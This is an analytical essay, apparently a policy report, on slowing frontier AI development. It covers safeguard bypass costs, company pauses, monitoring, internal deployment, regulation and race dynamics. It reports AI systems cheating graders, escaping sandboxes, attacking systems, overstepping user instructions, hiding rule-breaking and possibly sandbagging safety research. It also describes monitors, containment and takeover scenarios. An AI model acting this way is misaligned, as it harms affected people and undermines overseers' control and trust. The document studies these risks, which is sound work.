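Another possible standard would require a company to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The tests of Anthropic's models described so far would not meet it. Fable 5's public programme was about 200,000 attempts too short. The tests of the company's newest published classifier design found one serious bypass, so they would have needed about 474,000 attempts, more than twice as many as the testers made. A developer could pass by paying for more attempts, but these would add little protection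 if testers just repeated familiar attacks.

Requiring a safety case would shift attention from whether a safeguard can be bypassed to whether harm would follow. A closed model with strong biological safeguards could meet the requirement even if experts sometimes bypass them, provided that a bypass takes a novice long enough and the company can respond in time. The requirement would be much harder to meet for a model that can write working cyberattacks, unless the company restricts that ability to vetted users.

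The most demanding standard is that a bypass must cost more than the harm is worth to the attacker. Many closed models may already meet it for everyday misuse, because a scammer who can use a free open-weight model has little reason to pay for a bypass. A ransomware gang that hopes to collect $1 million would pay $6,000 for a bypass, so a public model that gave it a real advantage would fail this standard. For terrorists and governments, the value of an attack may be impossible to measure in money. The company would then have to make a bypass cost more than the attacker can spend, which might be possible against a novice with $30,000 but not against a state.

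Safeguards on open-weight models have to meet a stricter version of every standard, because they would have to withstand any attack anyone invents for as long as downloaded copies remain useful. No current method comes close to showing that a safeguard can do this for a model with seriously dangerous abilities.

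## Whether more time would produce better safety methods

Slowing down is worthwhile only if it helps safety research get further. If the missing methods depend on stronger models, or on an idea nobody has had yet, a company could wait a year and still face the same problem. Two companies had to judge this in August 2026. OpenAI held back parts of its work on the Astra model while it strengthened its safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause.

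### What researchers would do with the time

Advocates of slowing down want time to study how current models misbehave, improve alignment training, read models' internal activity, and build test environments that models can't escape.

To study misbehaviour, researchers need a model strong enough to misbehave in ways they can learn from. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments (tasks with their tools and graders) in which Anthropic knew a model could cheat. Afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox in simulations, attacked simulated outside companies, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The researchers had found a cause they could act on, using a model they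 already had.

More time would allow more experiments like this one, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of misalignment. Tests can also mislead. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a model trained to cheat cheated less often when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating.

Improving alignment training partly means repairing such environments, and Anthropic had too few people to do it. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to review each one that the automated checks flagged. It also found that some training runs had accidentally graded the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments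 for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated those only after repairing them.

Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because reviewers had dismissed warnings as false alarms. Anthropic thinks these lapses may have contributed to three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. A month of repairs also leaves the deeper problem of generalisation unsolved. Pachocki warns that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by a wide enough margin. Nobody can say how long it would take to develop a better theory, or whether more staff would speed it up.

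Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, which consists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns these numbers into text using two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. Training does not require the descriptions to be true, so researchers have to confirm the findings by other means. They also need access to the model's internals,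 which outsiders seldom get for a closed model.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how a neural network works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December why the team now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. The complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translation, though these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The company also needs to explain incidents like those of July, and it shares Pachocki's worry that a model's written reasoning will reveal less and less. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier, in Smith (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

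Two leading teams have moved away from seeking a complete understanding of neural networks. This complicates the case for delay, because that is the kind of project that should benefit most from a long slowdown. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would probably go into better monitors and explanations of particular failures, which are worth having but fall well short of guaranteeing safety.

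Hardening test environments needs the least new science. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added software that blocks escape attempts. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, since agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused for longer, stopping its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents took action against real people during one of them. It reported the incident in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of the paused tests. Several AISI teams worked on these changes, with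 help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Both organisations mostly needed engineers to stop and make fixes they already understood.

### What OpenAI gained from its slowdown

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the company's earlier posts give a fairly full timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, including some of Astra's training |
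| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and paused internal work with the model that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs went ahead |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

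The slowdown had two causes. OpenAI paused training because of the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra took no part, and the finding of 7 August then led to stricter rules for Astra. Further tests removed the doubt about its abilities, as Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The large training run that OpenAI delayed was for future versions of the model, so the delay did not directly postpone the September release.

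Most of the new safeguards contain or monitor models. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from its other networks, so that breaking one component would not be enough for a model to escape. Its new monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

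OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of computing, a company could therefore do about a sixth less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). This part of the delay from safety measures lasts as long as the monitoring stays on, so a single pause would not eliminate it.

The published test results are encouraging. On a set of cybersecurity bypass tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built simulations from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests when it ran without its public safeguards, and Astra attempted none.

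These figures compare two different models, but judging the pause requires comparing the same model before and after it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to several long-running projects, some of which changed its earliest stage of training, so a few weeks in August can't account for much of the improvement. The simulations also resembled an incident OpenAI had just studied in detail. In AISI's own simulations, however, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors.

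So those weeks probably gave OpenAI wider monitoring and stronger isolation, but little progress on alignment. Its later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its fixes for one model were not enough for the next.

### Why Anthropic saw no need to pause

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its training pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the risk report's safeguards.

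Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors: how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thinks its models probably can't do much in secret, because in tests they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at leaving things out of their chains of thought. It expects little catastrophic harm from the faults it already knows about, and thinks a severe fault that affected the model's behaviour in many situations would very probably have been noticed. It is less sure about faults that appear only in unusual situations, but expects its safeguards to limit the damage. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

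Much of this depends on Anthropic noticing when something goes wrong, and its record that summer was poor. It discovered its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact. thezvi points out, and Anthropic concedes, that several of the other claims fail if the models have strong hidden abilities. The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model it uses internally. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

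The two companies disagreed less than it appeared. Anthropic was assessing existing models, whereas OpenAI's longest hold was on training for future ones. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. A company can reasonably decide that it needs no general pause and still stop the particular work it can't yet do safely. Helen Toner, quoted by Axios, similarly described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, with no fixed length of delay.

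### Effort and weakening tools

Opponents of a slowdown can point to safety work that progressed quickly even as capabilities grew quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

In February, Anthropic also set a goal of matching the combined efforts of all the participants in its bounty programme at finding bypasses of its chemical and biological classifiers. It was only moderately confident of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties for its biological weapons classifiers.

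In both cases the company knew what success would look like, which made it easier to make progress by adding staff and computing. But the effort also slowed some other work. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features, and some of its researchers moved from training new models to working on safeguards. A company with a limited number of skilled people can't always do more safety work without doing less of something else.

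However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

If a tool gets weaker with each stronger model, delay helps even before anyone improves the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of serious misconduct, each new generation of models lowers that by ten percentage points, and research raises it by five between generations. After two generations, the monitor catches 80%. If generations come half as often, research adds ten points between them and the monitor stays at 90%. A company could get the same result without slowing down if its research progressed twice as fast. Whether hiring would achieve that depends on whether the field lacks people or ideas, and monitoring may well lack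 both.

### Whether AI will do the safety research

OpenAI hopes to overcome such shortages by building an automated researcher and working with it on alignment. Its agents already do a good deal of research. But Fortune (2026) reported that a person still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, and that people set the research priorities. At Anthropic, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of a set of hard problems from the company's past work, according to thezvi. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

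Senior people at both companies expect AI research to be fully automated fairly soon. Lermen (2026) reports that Pachocki predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of that year.

Opponents of a slowdown can argue that it would use scarce time on slow human research, when AI might soon do the same work in a fraction of the time. Supporters can reply that the same systems will also speed up capability research, perhaps by more. Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI can take over 80% of capability research, that research takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the time it used to, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI can take over only half of safety research, that research takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the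 time it used to, so it goes about 1.8 times faster and would still fall behind capability research.

There is some reason to expect such a gap. Anthropic could automate the search for bypasses because a bypass either works or doesn't. It is much harder to check whether a new training method makes a model honest when nobody is watching, and a convincing wrong answer might go unnoticed for a long time. Capability researchers also make mistakes, but benchmarks and customers tend to expose them sooner. A misaligned model might also do safety research badly on purpose, which Anthropic lists among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

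Before a company can rely on an automated alignment researcher, it needs ways to check the researcher's work and motives. People will have to develop at least the first such methods with current models. Even someone who expects AI to do most safety research by 2028 therefore has a reason to want more time before then.

### Measuring the next slowdown

OpenAI's figures can't separate the effect of its pause from the effect of the earlier work on Astra, but a company could plan its next slowdown so that its effect can be measured separately. It could keep one model unchanged throughout and have equally skilled testers attack it at the start and at the end, each time with the latest safeguards in place. It could stage incidents of misconduct and count how many its monitors caught. It should also record how many people and how much computing moved to safety work, because it would learn very little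 from a delay in which nobody changed what they were doing.

The results of a slowdown would need to be compared with those of ordinary months. The 40-fold gain that AISI measured in biological safeguards came without any industry-wide pause, so a slowdown would have to be very productive to stand out there. In monitoring, the recent trend is downward, so a smaller gain would stand out.

Testing safety methods on the next, stronger model would best show whether a delay had produced lasting improvement. Suppose that during a delay, a monitor improved from catching 80% of staged misconduct to catching 95%. If it also caught 95% with the new model, the company would have a method that works for at least one more generation of models. If it fell back to 80%, the company would need a similar delay for each new model.

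Automated research needs a separate trial. A company could insert deliberate errors into some of the safety studies its models produce and count how many expert reviewers miss. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, including errors that favoured the model, OpenAI's plan would look much safer than it does now.

Most of the pauses of 2026 lasted between two weeks and two months, and companies used them largely to work through a backlog of engineering problems. None was long enough to test Amodei's claim about an extra year or two. If longer pauses keep producing better monitoring and alignment after the backlog is gone, that will support his claim. If the gains stop after about a month, short pauses for specific repairs would achieve nearly as much as long ones.

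## Which step to slow: training, internal use or public release

A slowdown helps only if it applies to the step where the danger arises. Most rules for frontier models apply when a company releases one, and many voluntary delays also postpone release. Measures at that step protect better against misuse by the public than against misaligned models inside the company.

### The gap between internal and public models

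Companies use their new models before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026), a legal commentary, says that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

If a company delays release but keeps using the model, this gap widens. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that such delays may do more harm than good. Its author mainly worries about a takeover, either by a misaligned AI or by a few people using an AI that obeys only them.

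Suppose a company uses a model for AI research, and the model builds a stronger successor that might be able to seize power once it is public. The successor's aims depend on the model that built it, so if that model was misaligned, the decisive mistake happened inside the company months before release. Intervening at release may then be too late. By that point, the successor might be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful. The author accepts that taking over from inside a company requires more capability than doing so after release, so in theory a company could keep a dangerous model in-house until it was safe. But the author thinks this is very unlikely to work.

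Delaying public release also leaves governments, outside researchers and the public less time to see what AI can do and react to it, while insiders have the strongest models to themselves. Giving access to a few partners preserves only some of the benefits of release. The author therefore tentatively advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would prefer that the company release it before using it for that research.

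This argument depends on a fault in one model carrying over to the next, and on tests before release missing it. Its example of both is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that shows how such a chain of events could unfold but not how likely it is. People still set research priorities at the leading companies, so today's models have less influence over their successors than the argument implies. That will change if AI research becomes fully automated.

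Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, supports the author's view that companies check internal use too lightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had run before wide internal use of a model. The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals. Staff began using the model on 24 February and went on to record a few dozen significant incidents. An early version published internal technical material against a user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In rare cases, early versions tried to hide that they had broken a rule. The review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when staff started using them.

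The same record shows why a company might want some internal use first. Anthropic discovered the problems by monitoring its staff's use of the model, then changed the training and saw no equally severe misconduct in the final version. The post gives this some weight but favors starting with lower-stakes work than AI research. That order is sensible but hard to enforce at a company where much of the ordinary programming helps build the next model.

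### When holding back release helps

The case for delaying release is strongest when the danger is misuse, because a delay gives defenders a head start. Release is also hard to undo. Even a company that can switch off its model, as Anthropic did in June, can't take back attacks that people have already built with it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. But it argues that the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and that delay is probably harmful in the longer term because society will be less prepared. It also considers always keeping public models well behind the most capable ones, so that defenders have better tools than attackers. This strategy would be expensive and require discipline, and it could backfire if public capabilities later jumped anyway.

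The author also concedes that release speeds up rivals. Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, which brings more powerful AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A smaller lead could also be a benefit because it makes it harder for one company to dominate. Companies can limit how much a release helps rivals by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

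### What the Mythos delay achieved

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. It instead offered the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public.

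Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, but maintainers had patched only 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost nothing was patched and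 that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic answers that publishing details before flaws are patched would help attackers. Withholding details until then is standard practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the totals.

In September, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger for findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then and had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The findings were also less serious than they had seemed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

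A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they complete repairs. Large companies that could fix their own code gained a good deal from this one. Open-source projects gained much less because they lacked people to check and repair flaws, and a longer delay would not have supplied them. On 21 August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The delay would probably have achieved more if that money had been available in April.

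Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the release of a public model of this class came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as versions of a new model, so the public never received Mythos Preview itself. In September the less restricted Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had in effect released most of the model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones, which let people see how capable AI had become without giving everyone its full hacking skill.

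The delay most clearly hurt defenders who were not partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, which still left out nearly everyone. Wider access can lead to quick repairs. In three weeks, business customers using a security tool based on the weaker Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, though Anthropic did not report how serious these were. Outside safety researchers also lost time with the model, while Anthropic's staff used it throughout.

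The post argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That sets the bar for delay too high, since a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would justify waiting a few months even though it would fall far short of global catastrophe. Nobody can know how many attacks the delay prevented, but given the flaws that partners fixed, it was a reasonable precaution. The delay did not reduce the risks of using the model inside Anthropic.

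### Matching the delay to the threat

The table gives the likely effect of slowing each step while the other two continue as before.

| Threat | Slowing training | Slowing internal use | Delaying public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | Helps, though defenders also wait for better tools | Does almost nothing | Helps for some months, if defenders repair flaws in that time |
| Misuse in biology | Helps by postponing the ability | Does almost nothing | Helps until filters are reliable |
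| Misaligned agents | Helps if researchers use the time to improve alignment and containment | Helps most, especially before a model works on its successor | Protects customers from accidents, but harms if the model is meanwhile building its successor unseen |
| Concentration of power | Helps if the leading company slows, harms if only its rivals do | Helps by limiting what insiders alone can do | Harms, because insiders keep the strongest model to themselves |

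In biology, where defence is probably harder than patching software, companies can use a filter instead of delaying a model, as happened with Fable 5. Filters work less well for hacking, because a model that refuses security work also hampers defenders.

Only slowing training could help against all four threats. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should act at this stage, because somebody could steal or leak a dangerous model as soon as it exists, and because a capable enough model might recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since the agents did their damage during testing. But slowing training also delays the model's benefits, including its use in defence.

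### Which step the rules reach

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses the step just before a model leaves the company. It directs agencies to test models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", a stage that may come well before public release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that officials had considered a 90-day review, and suggests that companies may find it hard in practice to decline to take part.

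The order does not restrict training or internal use. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, a full 30-day window before the partners got access on 7 April would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The tests also cover only hacking, so a dangerously misaligned model could pass them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use as well as public release. The post from the AI Futures Project lists both among the laws that could delay public release, because they require a transparency report before a company offers a new frontier model to outsiders, but it does not mention internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the laws require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers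 must also review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter.

These duties are weaker than they look because neither law defines "extensively" and regulators receive summaries they cannot independently check. A model can also change a great deal between quarterly reports. New York will require developers to register, so the state will know who is building frontier models but not which models they use internally. The RAISE Act does not take effect until the start of 2027.

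In the European Union, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, and its definition of that term includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". Pistillo finds it plausible that a model built into such a system counts as being on the market, which would trigger the Act's obligations for models. But the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research and testing done before a system enters service.

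A company could claim the Act's research exemption for a model that is working on its successor. Kwon and Casper think this claim should fail, because speeding up the development of a commercial product is not purely scientific work. They read the exemption as meant for systems built for science, such as deliberately flawed models that safety researchers study. Their reading fits the word "sole" in the exemption better than the company's would, but Pistillo treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question. Kwon and Casper write that even if the Act applies, regulators would mostly receive a company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, with no detailed report on a model used only internally.

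None of these rules requires a company to get outside approval before it trains a model or uses it to work on the next one. The company therefore makes the decision that matters most for the risk from misaligned agents. OpenAI showed in August that a company can pause internal work until its security improves, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

### What would settle the question

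Researchers could test the main assumption behind the AI Futures Project's argument. They could give a small model a known fault, such as a habit of cheating its graders, and have it help train a successor. Testers who had not been told about the fault would then examine the successor as they would before a public release. If the fault rarely carried over, or the testers nearly always found it, a strict check before release might be enough. If it often carried over unnoticed, companies would need to intervene before a model starts work on its successor. The results would be more convincing if they also held for more capable models, because a small model may be too weak to hide anything.

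For misuse, companies could publish the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed by the day of release, and security firms could count later attacks on the unfixed ones. A delay that raised the share from 14% to 80% would be easy to defend. If the share barely rose after the first two months, the company would do better to pay for repairs than to wait longer.

Regulators also need to know how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Companies could report when staff first used each model and how it compared with the best public model at the time. They could easily add this to the quarterly summaries that California already requires. If the gap is two months, as METR estimates, a short delay in release adds little to the danger of concentrated power. If internal models were a year ahead and doing most of the research, delaying only the public release would be much harder to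 justify.

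## Whether one company can slow down alone

A company that slows its training, internal use or releases bears the losses from the delay, while a rival that carries on may take its customers and its lead. If every company expects this, they may all keep their pace, even if all would prefer a slower race. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back without any agreement, but only for weeks or months, and Google launched models rapidly.

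### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

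Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. A company that races then gets 2 if its rival slows down and −1 if its rival races, while a company that slows down still gets 3 and 0. Slowing down is therefore better whatever the rival does, provided the regulator can detect racing. If the regulator catches a racer with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q, and slowing down is better only when q is above one half. Doubling the penalty to 4 lowers the required probability to one quarter.

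Suppose a third company, C, stays outside the agreement and races without penalty, and a company still gets 0 if it slows while another races and 1 if it races alongside another. A and B now get 0 each if they keep their agreement. The penalty still stops them from cheating, because a company that cheated would get 1 − 2 = −1. But without an agreement they would get 1 each, so they have no reason to sign one. The agreement is worthwhile again if C is too far behind to catch up during the slowdown, because A and B can then expect about 3 each.

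These payoffs leave out shared danger. Suppose that any racing lowers the payoffs of both A and B by a further 2, because a disaster would hurt everyone. With no regulator and no C, a lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing. If both race, each gets −1, and a company that slows against a racer gets −2. Each company's best choice is now to do what the other does. Two companies that took the danger seriously could slow down together without a penalty, as long as each could see that the other was slowing.

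Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. The model also includes the enmity between teams, e. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

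If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is one half. Adding a third team lowers safety to one third and raises the chance of disaster to two thirds. The main finding is that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

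In the model, the first powerful AI decides everything, safety only slows a team down, and teams can't make agreements. These assumptions don't describe today's companies well. Companies sell competing products side by side, they decide again how careful to be with each new AI model, and customers may pay for safety. The finding about information is still a useful warning, because publishing how capable each company's AI models are could encourage companies just behind the leader to cut corners on safety.

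### What followed the September endorsements

The industry leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September 2026 differed in what they committed to. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would take on embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Neither reply, as Berkowitz quotes them, included a commitment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

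Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman accepted that they could start, saying that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI had already slowed work on Astra over the summer, and at the end of September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

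On 30 November, Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety work. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

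Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked it behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI had withheld. Google may have trained some of the four before September, so the count doesn't show how fast it was developing new ones, but the releases don't suggest restraint. Constantin notes that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap.

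The simple game predicts that no company slows down alone, which was partly wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI. One reason is that a company can delay by a few weeks without dropping out of the race. Another is that a company suffers from its own accidents, as OpenAI did in July. Investors also did not punish Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show why, and investors may have judged that a six-week delay would cost the company little.

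Amodei argues that restraint can benefit a company through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game's terms, this raises the payoff for slowing. He concedes that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his thezvi blog, that Anthropic therefore also encourages rivals to race to superintelligence, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate.

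The game is better at explaining why the delays were short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could erase nearly half of it.

### How promises to pause changed

The companies' own safety policies show the same pressure. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

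OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, would have stopped further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version still requires safeguards during the development of such models, but it adds that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

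Google DeepMind said in its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework that it would pause development or deployment, or take additional precautions, if a model neared a dangerous level before protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

All three companies thus made their caution depend more openly on what others do. That is not necessarily bad, because a coordinated slowdown needs companies to promise to slow down if their rivals do. But a clause like OpenAI's instead allows weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak. The record is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Anthropic's latest steps, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh.

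### The limit set by China

China is the most important competitor in this argument. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects that kept their pace would otherwise overtake them. According to Parekh, Amodei said in November that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

Suppose American companies have a nine-month lead and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. If the American companies worked at half speed, they would lose the lead after 18 months, having done work that normally takes nine. At three-quarters speed, they would lose it after 36 months, having done work that normally takes 27. Either way, they would gain nine extra months to do the same work. In general, a slowdown can gain no more time than the lead it uses up.

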